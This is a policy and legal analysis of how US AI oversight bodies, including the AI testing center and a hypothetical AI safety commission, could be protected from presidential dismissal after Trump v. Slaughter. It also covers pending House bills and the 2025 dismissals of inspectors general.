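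A White House spokesperson defended emptying the board by telling Nature that United States v. Arthrex, a 2021 Supreme Court decision, had "raised constitutional questions" about a board whose members the Senate does not confirm. The Court held that patent judges could not make final decisions for the government unless the Senate had confirmed them or a confirmed superior could review their decisions. The point is not frivolous, because the science board has some authority over the foundation beyond advising it. But in Arthrex the Court solved the problem by letting the head of the patent office review the judges' rulings, and it left the judges in their posts. The White House also said it wanted Congress to update the law, which it could have requested without emptying the board first. Three months later the Union of Concerned Scientists had seen no news of a new board.

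A department can also keep a board's members but never convene them. Congress requires NIH to have a Scientific Management Review Board, which past leaders relied on for advice about major reorganizations. NIH did not convene it in 2025, when it cut thousands of research projects and reduced its institutes' autonomy, Scientific American reported. Across the health department, advisory committees held 91 public meetings that year, compared with an average of 255 a year over the previous decade.

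The closest comparison for AI is between the Homeland Security board and the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, which Congress requires. The Homeland Security board was gone within two months. The Department of Commerce still lists the statutory committee among NIST's advisory boards, with no sign that it has ended. The committee very likely survived the February 2025 closures because of its statute, since Commerce was choosing among discretionary boards. But it had no meetings on its calendar in July 2026, so the public was getting no more advice from it than from the abolished board. Because the statute kept the committee in existence, a later president could revive it by appointing members and calling a meeting, without creating a new body.

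Congress can write stricter instructions. The annual defense act that became law in December 2025 requires a steering committee on AI to meet at least once every three months and to report to Congress by January 31, 2027. Missing a meeting or the report would clearly break the law, and members of Congress could point to the breach. However, the Institute for Law & AI notes that the act gives the committee no staff or budget of its own, so its busy senior members may be tempted to hand the work to subordinates. The committee could therefore meet its deadlines without putting much effort into the work.

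### The bills to put the testing center into law

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, is behind the two main proposals. H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act, covers only the center. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft that Obernolte wrote with Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, covers much more, including preemption of state AI laws. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the draft takes its text on the center from an older bipartisan bill.

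Both the draft and the narrower bill would require the Secretary of Commerce to establish a center within 60 days, a requirement that neither Trump nor Biden faced. The table compares the draft with the narrower bill as the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would amend it.

| | H.R. 9363, substitute text | Great American AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|
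| Location | Inside NIST | Secretary's choice |
| Director | Secretary appoints, acting through the head of NIST. No fixed term or for-cause protection. | Secretary appoints. No fixed term or for-cause protection. |
| Money authorized | $20 million a year, 2027 to 2032 | $100 million a year, 2027 to 2029, plus fees from large developers and licensed auditors |
| Publication | Director may publish test results | No duty to publish individual test results. Director must publish summaries of outside audits. |
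| Annual report to Congress | From the secretary | From the director |
| White House talks on AI policy | Director must be included | Director must be included |
| Expiry | Five years after enactment | Three years after enactment |

Either text would fix the center's most obvious weakness, which is that a secretary can close it with an internal decision. The guaranteed place in White House policy talks would also make the center harder to bypass, although it would not have stopped Trump from giving the classified cyber tests to other agencies in June 2026.

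Much of what happened to the center in 2026 would still have been legal. Commerce could have dismissed Collin Burns after four days as director, since neither text limits the grounds for dismissal. The three-month deadline for appointing a director applies only to the first one, so a vacancy like the one that began in July could last indefinitely.

H.R. 9363 would protect publication a little. It lets the center's director decide whether to publish, so a White House instruction to pause reports, like the one in June, would not by itself stop them. But a director who published anyway would depend on the goodwill of a secretary who could dismiss them the same day. The version prepared for introduction, the House Science Committee's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), required the director to publish the standards and guidelines that the center helped to develop. The substitute dropped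 that requirement, and both versions made publishing test results optional.

The expiry dates are the more serious weakness because they reverse the advantage of a statute. While the law is in force, the center's opponents need a majority in Congress to abolish it, but as the expiry date approaches, its supporters need a majority to keep it in law. If Congress passed the Great American draft early in 2027, the center's protection would end early in 2030, about a year into the next presidency. Under H.R. 9363, it would last until early 2032. After either expiry, the center could continue as a discretionary body, as exposed as it is now. The dates do have a reasonable purpose, since a law about AI written in 2026 may be outdated by 2030 and a deadline forces Congress to reconsider it.

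Another House bill, H.R. 8516, would require the head of NIST to establish the center "subject to the availability of appropriations", according to the text on the tracking site Bill Sponsor. That phrase weakens the requirement, because the duty to have a center would not apply if Congress provided no money.

Of all these texts, H.R. 9363 probably has the best prospects. It gives the center no power to regulate, while the Great American draft would have it license the private auditors who check AI developers and refer violations to the Attorney General. That would make the center more useful but also give it more opponents. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) noted that the White House had been skeptical of strict requirements for companies.

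The House Science Committee approved H.R. 9363 unanimously on June 25, 2026, a week after its introduction. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), Obernolte called the bill's $20 million "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the center needed. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the limit of 15 on technical experts the center could hire under special pay rules. The committee's vote is the last action listed on the American Institute of Physics' bill tracker page, *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026).

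In July Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, a separate bill drawn from the Great American draft. It covers audits and transparency reports (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). In August Representative Suhas Subramanyam was pressing for a September committee vote on the bill, with new language on containing AI systems (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*).

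Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will have to start again. The quickest route may be to attach the center's provisions to the annual defense bill. Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, observed that most successful federal AI legislation since late 2022 has passed as part of that bill.

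## Protection against dismissal after Trump v. Slaughter

None of the bills to write the testing center into law would limit the grounds on which a secretary could dismiss its director. Congress has traditionally limited such grounds through for-cause protection, which it has given to the leaders of dozens of agencies since 1887. On June 29, 2026, six of the nine Supreme Court justices held in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress may not give this protection to members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair competition and the deception of consumers. The ruling doesn't affect the testing center's directors, who never had such protection, but it restricts how Congress could design a replacement for the center, especially one with power over AI developers.

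### How the protection worked

The FTC was the model for many later agencies. It has five commissioners who serve staggered seven-year terms, and no more than three can belong to the same party. The president could dismiss a commissioner only for cause, such as neglect of duty. A president who disliked a commissioner's votes had to wait for the term to end.

Under Supreme Court decisions of 1901 and 1903, the president also had to tell an officer with a fixed term and for-cause protection what the charges were, and allow a reply, before the dismissal took effect. An officer who thought the charges inadequate could go to court, and a judge could order back pay or reinstatement. Inspectors general have weaker protection. The president must give Congress notice and reasons for removing one, but the law does not list which reasons are acceptable.

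In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic members, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He cited no fault and told them that keeping them on was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. The statute did not allow dismissal over differing priorities, so the main question was whether the statute was constitutional. A district judge ordered Slaughter's reinstatement, and an appeals court left the order in force because the Supreme Court had upheld the same restriction in 1935. The Supreme Court then suspended the order and took the case itself.

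### From Myers to the Wilcox stay

The Constitution has no rule on dismissing officers apart from impeachment, so the courts have had to infer one. *Myers v. United States* (1926) arose because President Wilson had dismissed Frank Myers, the postmaster of Portland, Oregon, without the Senate consent that an 1876 law required. The Court ruled for the government. Chief Justice Taft reasoned that a president can carry out the laws only through other people, and so must be able to remove "those for whom he can not continue to be responsible". But the 1876 law did not limit the grounds for dismissal, so whether Congress could do that was still open to argument.

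The test case began when President Roosevelt dismissed William Humphrey, a conservative FTC commissioner, in a one-line letter that gave no cause. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and his executor sued for the unpaid salary. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the justices ruled unanimously against Roosevelt. They called the FTC's work partly "quasi-legislative", because it filled in the details of a general standard set by Congress, and partly "quasi-judicial", because it heard cases and advised courts. They concluded that the FTC exercised "no part of the executive power" and that *Myers* did not apply. This description was doubtful even in 1935, since the FTC could already investigate companies and bring charges against them. Congress still relied on the ruling and created many more agencies on the same model over the next nine decades.

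In *Morrison v. Olson* (1988), the Court voted seven to one to uphold protection against dismissal for an independent counsel, a prosecutor who investigated crimes by high officials. A prosecutor plainly exercises executive power, so the Court needed a different justification from the one it gave in 1935. It asked whether the limit on dismissal interfered with the president's own constitutional duties, a test that left Congress considerable room to protect officials. But the Court also conceded in a footnote that the FTC's powers would now count as executive "at least to some degree", which removed the stated reason for the 1935 decision.

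Under *Seila Law v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2020), the general rule became that a president may dismiss executive officers at will. The Court recognized only two exceptions, for expert boards with several members and for inferior officers with limited duties. The bureau's single director fitted neither and lost protection against dismissal. Three justices, Roberts, Alito and Kavanaugh, added that Congress might fix the problem by putting a board in charge of the bureau. All three joined the *Slaughter* majority six years later, so the members of an AI regulator designed on that suggestion would still have lost the protection.

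By then President Trump had dismissed dozens of protected board members, and members of at least eight agencies had sued, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). Lower courts reinstated Gwynne Wilcox of the National Labor Relations Board, which handles disputes between employers and unions, and Cathy Harris of the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals. The Supreme Court suspended both orders in *Trump v. Wilcox* (2025). It thought the two boards probably exercised "considerable executive power", and that the government risked more from keeping an officer it had lawfully dismissed than an officer risked from being wrongly kept out. The 1935 precedent was still formally in force, but it now gave little practical help to officials who wanted to stay in their jobs while they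 sued. The justices exempted the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, from this reasoning in advance, calling it a "uniquely structured, quasi-private entity", according to the Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire independent agency heads*.

### The majority's argument in Slaughter

Chief Justice Roberts, writing for the Supreme Court, began with the clause that places "the executive Power" in a single president. The Constitution's drafters had considered an executive council and rejected it, partly because the members of a group can blame one another when something goes wrong. One person cannot carry out every law, so the president works through officers. Roberts reasoned that these officers exercise the president's power and have none of their own. If they could use it against the president's wishes, he argued, it would no longer belong to one person, so the president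 must be able to dismiss them at will.

Roberts drew historical support from a debate in 1789, when the First Congress was creating a department of foreign affairs. A draft of the bill made the department's head "removable by the President". Members who believed that the president already had this power objected that the phrase made it look like a grant from Congress. They had the phrase replaced with a clause that assumed the president already had the power. Congress did the same for the departments of war and the treasury. Roberts concluded that the power comes from the Constitution, and that Congress can no more limit it than it can limit the power to pardon.

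The Court then used the reasoning of *Humphrey's Executor* to reject its result. The 1935 decision covered only agencies with no executive power, and later rulings classified more and more agency functions as executive. In 1976 the Court held that suing to enforce a law is executive, and in 1983 it held that making binding rules under a statute is too, so an agency like the FTC could no longer qualify. Roberts wrote that all that remained of the precedent was the observation that an agency with no executive power need not fall under the rule, and the Court overruled "anything more". That observation is now the best hope for protecting an AI testing body.

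Roberts called the FTC "not a close case". The agency writes rules with the force of law, investigates companies, decides in its own proceedings whether they have broken the rules, and sues in federal court for penalties. The Court had already called each of these powers executive.

### The case for presidential control

A democratic argument underlies the legal one, and it applies with some force to AI. Someone has to decide how much risk from a new model the public should accept, and how long developers should wait for permission to release it. Technical experts can estimate the risk, but they have no special authority to decide how much of it is worth bearing. Voters can't dismiss a commissioner who gets this wrong, so they have to hold the president answerable for what the commissioner does. That is harder when the commissioner is protected from dismissal, because any president can then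 disclaim responsibility. Roberts wrote that when power is used badly under a single chief, people know whom to blame and "whom to fire".

A president also needs subordinates who will carry out the program that won the election. The majority quotes President Grant's objection to an earlier limit on dismissals: "What faith can an Executive put in officials forced upon him?" After the ruling, a president of either party no longer has to wait for the terms of a predecessor's commissioners to end at an agency like the FTC. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, a favorable commentary for The Daily Signal, Smith (2026) stresses that the power to dismiss them belongs to "any president". In *Supreme Court rules for presidential removal power in Trump v. Slaughter*, Caruso (2026) argues that the old arrangement let officials set policy and decide disputes affecting millions with "no meaningful check on their power".

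Supporters also doubt that insulation ever produced neutral experts. In a concurring opinion, Justice Gorsuch recounted how Humphrey got his seat on the FTC. Humphrey was a former congressman who had lost a Senate race, and his main qualification seems to have been party loyalty, along with ties to lumber companies that the FTC had investigated. Roberts added that agencies insulated from the president are still subject to politics, because Congress gains influence over them. He cited a 2001 article by Elena Kagan, who later became a justice and joined the dissent in this case. Feinstein's finding that independent agencies also appear more independent of Congress is evidence against Roberts's claim, but it does not help the agencies' case much, because an agency that neither elected branch controls is even harder to hold to account.

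Slaughter's lawyers had argued that courts should uphold any "reasonable" restriction on dismissal. The majority's last point is that this standard has no obvious limit. Roberts replied that it would let Congress remove the Department of Commerce or most of the Justice Department from the president's control.

### Sotomayor's dissent

Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justices Kagan and Jackson, first answered the majority's historical argument. The main question in 1789 was whether the president needed the Senate's agreement to dismiss an officer. No version of the bill dealt with limits on the president's reasons, and she cited scholars broadly sympathetic to the majority who accept that the debate left this open. The dissent is more convincing about what the House voted on. But Roberts's answer does not depend on the vote, because if the power comes from the Constitution, Congress cannot shrink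 it, whichever limit members had in mind. They then disagree about whether the power was ever unlimited, and Sotomayor pointed out that the British Parliament had often restricted the king's power to dismiss officials.

Her reply to the democratic argument is stronger. Elected officials created these agencies, and since 1887 Congress had repeatedly passed laws with for-cause protection, which more than a dozen presidents had accepted. They had decided that some judgments, such as those on nuclear safety or dangerous products, should not depend entirely on who holds office or whom that person wants to reward. On her account, the Court took that choice away from the elected branches in the name of democracy. Roberts responded that popularity does not make an unconstitutional arrangement valid. In 1983 the Court had struck down the legislative veto, which let Congress cancel executive decisions,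 although Congress had adopted nearly 300 such provisions over 50 years.

Sotomayor also argued that presidents already had considerable control over the FTC. They chose its chair, influenced its budget and could dismiss commissioners for cause, and its priorities changed from one administration to the next. She called accountability valuable but said the Constitution also allows for continuity and impartial administration.

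The majority's democratic argument is strong for an AI regulator that decides which models companies may release, because that decision trades one public interest against another. It is much weaker for a body that measures what AI models can do, because elected leaders have a poor claim to decide what a measurement found, though they have a good claim to decide how to respond to a dangerous result.

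### Gorsuch's warning about borrowed powers

Gorsuch agreed with the June 29 ruling but worried about its effects. Congress had given independent agencies broad powers to write rules and judge disputes, perhaps because it believed that no president would control them. Those powers have "just been reassigned to the President", he wrote, and Congress will find it hard to take them back because a president can veto the attempt. Congress may then need two-thirds of both houses to recover powers that it granted by simple majority.

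He was also concerned about what a president could do by using several agencies together. A company that had fallen out of favor might survive an investigation by the communications regulator and then face a new FTC rule against one of its ordinary business practices. An AI licensing agency would give a president one more way to apply such pressure. A hostile executive need not close the agency if it can use it to delay one developer's model and approve another's with little scrutiny. The administration's treatment of Anthropic in 2026 suggests that this worry is plausible.

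As a remedy, Gorsuch proposed that courts enforce other limits on agencies, including the rule that Congress may not give away its power to make laws. This would create a second legal risk for an AI regulator, because a statute that required it to forbid "unreasonably dangerous" models and left the rest to the regulator could be challenged on this ground even if nobody objected to the rules on dismissal. No other justice joined the concurrence, so this risk is harder to judge.

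### Why the Federal Reserve kept its protection

The same day, in *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the Supreme Court upheld for-cause protection for Federal Reserve governors. The majority consisted of Roberts, Kavanaugh and the three *Slaughter* dissenters. Trump had announced in August 2025 that he was dismissing one governor, Lisa Cook, over an allegation that she had committed mortgage fraud before her appointment. No president had previously tried to dismiss a governor in the central bank's 111 years.

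The majority reasoned that the Constitution could not forbid Congress from keeping monetary policy away from the president, since the founding generation had done so itself. In 1791 the First Congress chartered a national bank whose directors answered only to private stockholders, because Alexander Hamilton feared that even a suspicion of political manipulation would ruin its credit. The president appointed only five of the 25 directors of its successor, chartered in 1816. The modern Federal Reserve is far more powerful than either bank, but the majority thought it enough that the principle was the same.

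An AI oversight body could hardly point to a history like the Federal Reserve's. The closest founding-era equivalent of a testing institute may be the Mint Board, which oversaw the yearly testing of the nation's coins and included the chief justice. Sotomayor cited it in *Slaughter* as an early body beyond the president's full control. Roberts answered that most of its members were cabinet secretaries, whom the president could dismiss at any time, and that the president could probably have removed even the chief justice from the board. Since that example did not protect the FTC, it is unlikely to protect an AI regulator. An AI body could copy the Federal Reserve's structure, which includes regional banks owned by commercial banks, but then AI developers would own their overseer, and the body would still lack the Federal Reserve's history.

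Congress also could not easily protect AI overseers from dismissal by assigning AI oversight to the Federal Reserve. In a footnote, the majority said it was not approving additional regulatory powers for the central bank that have little to do with monetary policy.

The exception may not be entirely secure. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026), Justice Barrett wrote in dissent that the exception was in "serious tension" with *Slaughter*, and that the case did not raise the question because the government had not challenged the protection. Justice Thomas would have struck down the protection if the Court had to decide.

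*Cook* is more useful to a drafter for its account of how valid protection works. The government had argued that only the president could judge what counts as cause. The Supreme Court held that judges may review the decision, and that the threshold for the Federal Reserve is substantial and depends partly on how serious the alleged misconduct is and how closely it relates to the job. Cook was also entitled to an explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline. The president's social media post "Cook must resign, now!!!" did not meet this standard. The justices left open whether Trump had adequate cause, so he could try again with a proper procedure. Much of the ruling relied on old court decisions about the words "for cause", and a new statute would do better to list the grounds and the steps itself.

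### What Slaughter left open

Roberts included a short passage on the limits of the ruling. Thomas did not join it, but the other five members of the majority did, so it is part of the Court's opinion. The passage lists some of the questions the ruling leaves open, and the separate opinions and later commentary raise others.

The opinion does not expressly settle whether Congress can protect inferior officers from dismissal. In 1886 the Court held that Congress may restrict the dismissal of officers whom a department head appoints, and *Morrison* later extended protection to the independent counsel. The Court has not overruled either decision. Under H.R. 9363, the Secretary of Commerce would appoint the testing center's director, so Congress could add a sentence to the bill allowing the director to be dismissed only for cause. The 2010 decision against two layers of protection would not apply,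 because the secretary has no such protection and would still answer to the president. But the Congressional Research Service asks whether, after *Slaughter*, a president might dismiss such an officer directly and whether any limit on doing so would hold. Recent cases had also narrowed the exception to officers without policymaking or administrative authority. A director who only ran tests would therefore have a fair argument for protection, but the argument would be poor if the job also included setting national AI policy.

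Civil servants are in a similar position, since their protection against arbitrary dismissal rests largely on the same nineteenth-century cases. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the opinion's language was "exceptionally broad" and that the Court had noted no exception for civil servants. Sotomayor made the same complaint, observing that the majority had approved of a chain of dependence reaching down to the "lowest officers". Neither point amounts to a holding, and a court would have to go well beyond the facts of *Slaughter* to end the protection of an engineer who evaluates models.

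The Court also left open whether its ruling applies to specialized courts, such as the Tax Court and the Court of Federal Claims, because nobody had argued about them. Congress might want a similar tribunal to hear developers' appeals against an AI regulator. Sotomayor doubted that the majority could explain this exception, since it had treated the FTC's own decisions in disputes as executive. Relying on the exception to protect a new tribunal would be risky until the Court says more.

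The last open question matters most for AI testing. Roberts wrote that not every office Congress creates carries executive power. He contrasted the power to sue with powers of an "investigative and informative nature", which an earlier case had said might merely assist Congress in its own work. He also wrote that Congress may set up independent agencies "to assist it with its functions" but may not "foist" them on the president. The most practical version of the test, identified by the Congressional Research Service, is whether an agency carries out a mandate from Congress against private parties.

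### One AI agency in two versions

Suppose Congress creates an AI Safety Commission with five members, staggered seven-year terms and the FTC's old wording on dismissal. A new president dismisses one member over a policy disagreement, and the member sues.

In the first version, developers need the commission's license to release their most capable models. The commission writes the testing rules, holds hearings, fines developers that break the rules and sues those that do not pay. These are the FTC's three powers, applied to AI. A member who challenged their dismissal would almost certainly lose at the Supreme Court. Narrowing the commission's powers would hardly help. Even if Congress wrote the testing rules itself and left lawsuits to the Justice Department, the commission would still decide whether a particular company may sell a particular product. Roberts called an agency's execution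 of a mandate against private parties executive power, "no ifs, ands, or quasis about it".

If a dismissed member sued and lost, the commission would probably continue to exist. When the Supreme Court has found a protection against dismissal unconstitutional, it has usually struck down only that provision and left the rest of the statute in force. The president would then control a licensing power that Congress had intended for an independent body. Congress could prevent this with a fallback clause that ended the licensing power if a court struck down the protection. That would make sense only if Congress preferred no licensing to licensing under the president's control.

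In the second version, the commission tests models that developers choose to submit, publishes the results and reports to Congress. It cannot demand a model, fine anyone or sue. It has none of the FTC's three powers, and the member could quote both of Roberts's passages on bodies that inform or assist Congress. The 1935 decision also described the FTC's "investigations and reports" for Congress as help to the legislature.

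The government would have serious replies. *Slaughter* leaves room for such bodies but does not uphold the protection of any existing one, and anyone under the president's "general administrative control" must still be removable at will. Sotomayor's dissent listed the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical disasters, among the agencies likely to become purely executive. This is modest evidence because dissenting justices have a reason to describe a ruling as broad, but it shows that three justices did not consider investigative work clearly safe. The member would be more likely to win than lose, but the outcome is quite uncertain.

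Fairly small changes to the statute would alter the answer. The table gives rough estimates for the measuring version as Congress adds to it.

| Design of the commission | Would for-cause protection hold? | How certain |
|---|---|---|
| Tests volunteered models and reports to Congress and the public, outside any department | Probably | Moderately |
| Same work, but inside the Department of Commerce | Could go either way | Very uncertain |
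| Can also demand models or documents and sue developers that refuse | Probably not | Fairly |
| A failed test automatically bars a model from sale | Probably not | Fairly |
| Issues licenses, writes rules and imposes fines | No | Almost completely |

The second row is a problem for the existing testing center. The center belongs to a department that answers to the president, and since 2025 its tasks have included opposing foreign rules that would burden American companies. This work is much closer to ordinary executive business than measuring a model is. A bill to protect the center's leaders from dismissal would have a better chance in court if it moved such tasks elsewhere.

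The third row depends on who enforces. The Court has treated the power to sue as executive since 1976, so a commission that had to ask Congress to issue its subpoenas would be in a stronger legal position than one that could go to court itself. But that commission would also be slower, and a developer could use the delay to release the model before anyone had tested it.

Even a member with valid protection may spend a long time out of office. Slaughter's case took 15 months from dismissal to decision, while Cook stayed at work throughout. *Cook* confirmed that judges may keep an officer in post during a lawsuit if the officer is likely to win and meets the other usual conditions. In *Wilcox*, the Court worried about a dismissed officer continuing to exercise executive power. That concern would be weaker for a member of the measuring commission, who would only publish measurements.

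### The Blumenthal-Hawley proposal

The best-known American proposal for an AI licensing body resembles the first version. In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a short framework for AI legislation. Developers of advanced general-purpose models would have to register with an "independent oversight body", which would run a licensing system and could audit companies that applied. The framework called for strict conflict-of-interest rules for the body's staff but did not specify the grounds on which a president could dismiss its leaders.

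Before *Slaughter*, the obvious way to supply the missing rule was to copy the FTC's. That no longer works for a body that licenses companies, because Congress cannot stop a president from replacing its leaders over policy. The body could still be independent of the AI industry, since the ruling does not affect conflict-of-interest rules. The ruling also makes one of the framework's lesser ideas more valuable. The senators suggested that Congress consider letting state attorneys general, whom a president cannot dismiss, enforce the law alongside the federal body.

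Congress could also divide oversight between two agencies. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress remains free to break up agencies and distribute their powers, and it is equally free to divide powers between new ones. A protected commission could test models and publish the results, while an ordinary executive agency, whose leaders the president could dismiss, decided on licenses. A hostile president could then refuse to act on a bad result but would find it harder to keep the result from the public. The licensing agency would have to make its own decisions, because if it had to follow the test results, the commission would in effect be issuing the licenses, and its protection would probably fail.

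Other substitutes leave the president's power of dismissal intact but try to make it less useful. Congress can require Senate confirmation for more posts, set a quorum so that a board cannot act after mass dismissals, or have private auditors do some of the checking. Each has drawbacks. For example, a Senate that withholds confirmation to restrain a president also leaves the agency without a leader.

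## Notice and reasons: the inspectors general

Congress can also let a president dismiss an official for any reason but require advance notice and an explanation. After *Slaughter*, this looks like one of the legally safer ways to protect the leaders of an AI oversight body, because it doesn't limit the grounds for dismissal. Inspectors general, whose offices now audit how departments use AI, have worked under a rule of this kind since 1978. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed 17 of them in one evening without following the rule.

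### How Congress tightened the rule

The Inspector General Act of 1978 required the president to give both houses of Congress reasons for removing an inspector general. While the bill was pending in 1977, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive on constitutional questions, objected that the clause improperly restricted the president's "exclusive power" to remove officers. The Congressional Research Service answered that the clause did not restrict this power, because the removal did not depend on the explanation. *Congress's Anti-Removal Power* (Nielson and Walker, 2023) suggests that recent Supreme Court cases favor the Research Service's view.

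Ronald Reagan set out to remove every confirmed inspector general after winning the 1980 election. The Senate refused to confirm any replacements until he had renominated five of the people he dismissed and promised to support the system. The Inspector General Act required presidents to give Congress their reasons for a dismissal but set no deadline, so a president could still dismiss first and explain later. In 2008 Congress required presidents to give their reasons 30 days before a dismissal, which gives members time to object.

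President Obama got around the delay the following year by putting Gerald Walpin, the inspector general of the agency that runs national service programs, on paid leave for the 30 days. He told Congress only that he no longer had full confidence in Walpin. When senators objected, the White House supplied details, including a federal prosecutor's complaint about Walpin. An appeals court later ruled that putting an inspector general on leave is not removal. Trump also used leave and cited lost confidence in 2020. According to American Oversight's *Trump's Illegal Firing of Inspectors General*, one inspector general he removed that year had given Congress a whistleblower's complaint about Trump's dealings with Ukraine.

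Congress responded to both tactics in December 2022. A president must now give a "substantive rationale, including detailed and case-specific reasons" for removing an inspector general, so citing a loss of confidence is no longer enough. Putting an inspector general on leave requires a separate 15 days' notice. In the 30 days before a removal, the president may put the inspector general on leave only after finding that they are a threat in the workplace.

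The amendments made the president's duties more and more precise. None of them set out what should happen if a president ignored those duties.

### The dismissals of 2025

On Friday evening, January 24, 2025, Sergio Gor, who ran the White House personnel office, sent 17 inspectors general the same two-sentence email. He told them their jobs were ending immediately "due to changing priorities", according to Pasternak's *Undoing Accountability*, a 2026 report for the advocacy group Public Citizen. Agency heads then cut off the inspectors' access to buildings, devices and networks. Trump had not given Congress the 30 days' notice or any case-specific reasons.

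By Nielson and Walker's count, presidents had removed only three confirmed inspectors general in the four decades before 2023, but Trump called his dismissals "a very common thing to do". The White House described the inspectors general he dismissed as "rogue, partisan bureaucrats" (Government Executive, 2025) but gave Congress no evidence about any of them.

A better defense is that a president shouldn't have to work with watchdogs chosen by a predecessor. An inspector general decides which programs to investigate, and a bad choice can waste a department's time or damage its reputation unfairly. Soskin (2025), in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Hon. Eric J. Soskin*, told the court hearing the inspectors' lawsuit that at-will removal is the "overwhelming default rule" under the Constitution. Soskin had been the Transportation Department's inspector general until Trump dismissed him that January,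 so he was arguing against his own interest in getting the job back. His argument supports Trump's power to replace all 17, but it does less to explain why Trump could not first write to Congress and wait a month.

American Oversight, an advocacy group, points out that several of the 17 had looked into companies owned by Elon Musk, then a close ally of the president. This is weak evidence of a motive, because Trump dismissed so many at once that some were bound to have investigated a large government contractor.

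Retaliation is a more plausible explanation for some of the later dismissals. Pasternak counts at least four after January, and three of them came close in time to a complaint about the administration.

On February 10, the office of Paul Martin, inspector general of the US Agency for International Development (USAID), warned that staff cuts and a funding freeze had weakened the checks on $8.2 billion in humanitarian aid. Trump dismissed Martin the next day.

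At the Education Department, René Rocque became acting inspector general after Trump dismissed her boss, Sandra Bruce. On May 23 Rocque told House committees that the department was withholding documents and staff from her inquiry into its job cuts. Trump removed her 12 days later.

Joe Allen was the inspector general of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, whose director had accused several of Trump's opponents, including the Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook, of mortgage fraud. Allen had passed information about those accusations to prosecutors. In early November he was preparing to tell Congress that the agency was not cooperating with his office when Trump dismissed him too, according to press reports that Pasternak cites.

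Timing can't prove a motive, and Martin's office may have expected to lose its leader whatever it published. But detailed reasons would have been most useful in these cases, because Congress could have compared them with the dates.

### Who replaced them

Trump was slow to fill the posts. In October 2025, more than three quarters of the presidentially appointed inspector general positions were vacant. Six of the eight people he had appointed by early 2026 had held political or policy jobs in one of his administrations, and at least three had worked for the head of the agency they were supposed to investigate.

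Cheryl Mason was a senior adviser to the Secretary of Veterans Affairs until July 2025 and became the department's inspector general in August. Christopher Fox went from advising the Director of National Intelligence to investigating the director's office, and John Walk made a similar move at the Agriculture Department. T. March Bell, now the inspector general for health, told senators at his confirmation hearing that he would "support the initiatives of President Trump". Inside knowledge can make someone a better auditor, but a recent adviser may have to investigate decisions he or she helped to make.

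Katz and Alms (2026) found in *From Watchdogs to ‘Lapdogs’* that the inspectors general of cabinet departments issued 15 percent fewer audits and a quarter fewer investigative reports in the first half of the 2026 fiscal year than in the same months of 2020 to 2024. Their offices had also lost about 12 percent of their staff since 2024. That loss could account for much of the drop in audits, so the figures don't show how much the new leaders contributed.

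Mason's office also provides a counterexample. After she took over, it began reviewing the AI chat tools that clinicians use, and it published findings that criticized the department. But those findings concerned testing and record-keeping, and a secretary can accept such criticism more easily than an inquiry into his own conduct.

### Storch v. Hegseth

Eight of the 17, including Robert Storch of the Defense Department, sued in federal court in Washington on February 12, 2025. They asked the court to declare that their dismissals had no legal effect, let them return to work and award them back pay, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*. The government replied that the law did not require the president to wait 30 days after notifying Congress, according to Law360's *Storch et al v. Hegseth et al*. That reading is hard to reconcile with a statute that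 requires reasons "not later than 30 days before the removal". The government also didn't explain in its reply why Trump had sent no notice.

Two days after the inspectors general sued, Judge Ana Reyes threatened to sanction them if they did not withdraw an emergency request for reinstatement, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Trump fires HHS inspector general*. In March she asked what reinstatement would achieve if they "might serve only 30 days and while on administrative leave". In her September 24 ruling, she wrote that it was "obvious" that Trump had broken the law, but she declined to reinstate them.

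Reyes's reasoning depends on how little protection the statute gives inspectors general. A court will normally order reinstatement only to prevent irreparable harm, which is harm that money can't make good later. An official with valid for-cause protection has a right to the rest of a term, so an unlawful dismissal can take away years of decisions. Inspectors general have no such right, and Trump could have lawfully dismissed the same people by writing to Congress and waiting 30 days. They therefore lost only one more month in office. Money can replace a month's pay, and Reyes held that an "inability to perform their duties for 30 days is not irreparable harm", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025). Reinstatement would also have achieved little, since Trump could have sent the notice that afternoon.

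This is a convincing account of what the inspectors lost, but Congress lost more. It never received the reasons or the month to object, and it was not a party to the case. Chuck Schumer and 28 other Senate Democrats filed a brief supporting the inspectors, but they spoke for themselves, not for the Senate.

The lawsuit was also far too slow to protect a right that lasts 30 days. Reyes took more than seven months to rule, and by then Mason held one plaintiff's job. The ruling did not deter Trump, who the following month dismissed Parisa Salehi, the inspector general of the Export-Import Bank, again without proper notice or reasons.

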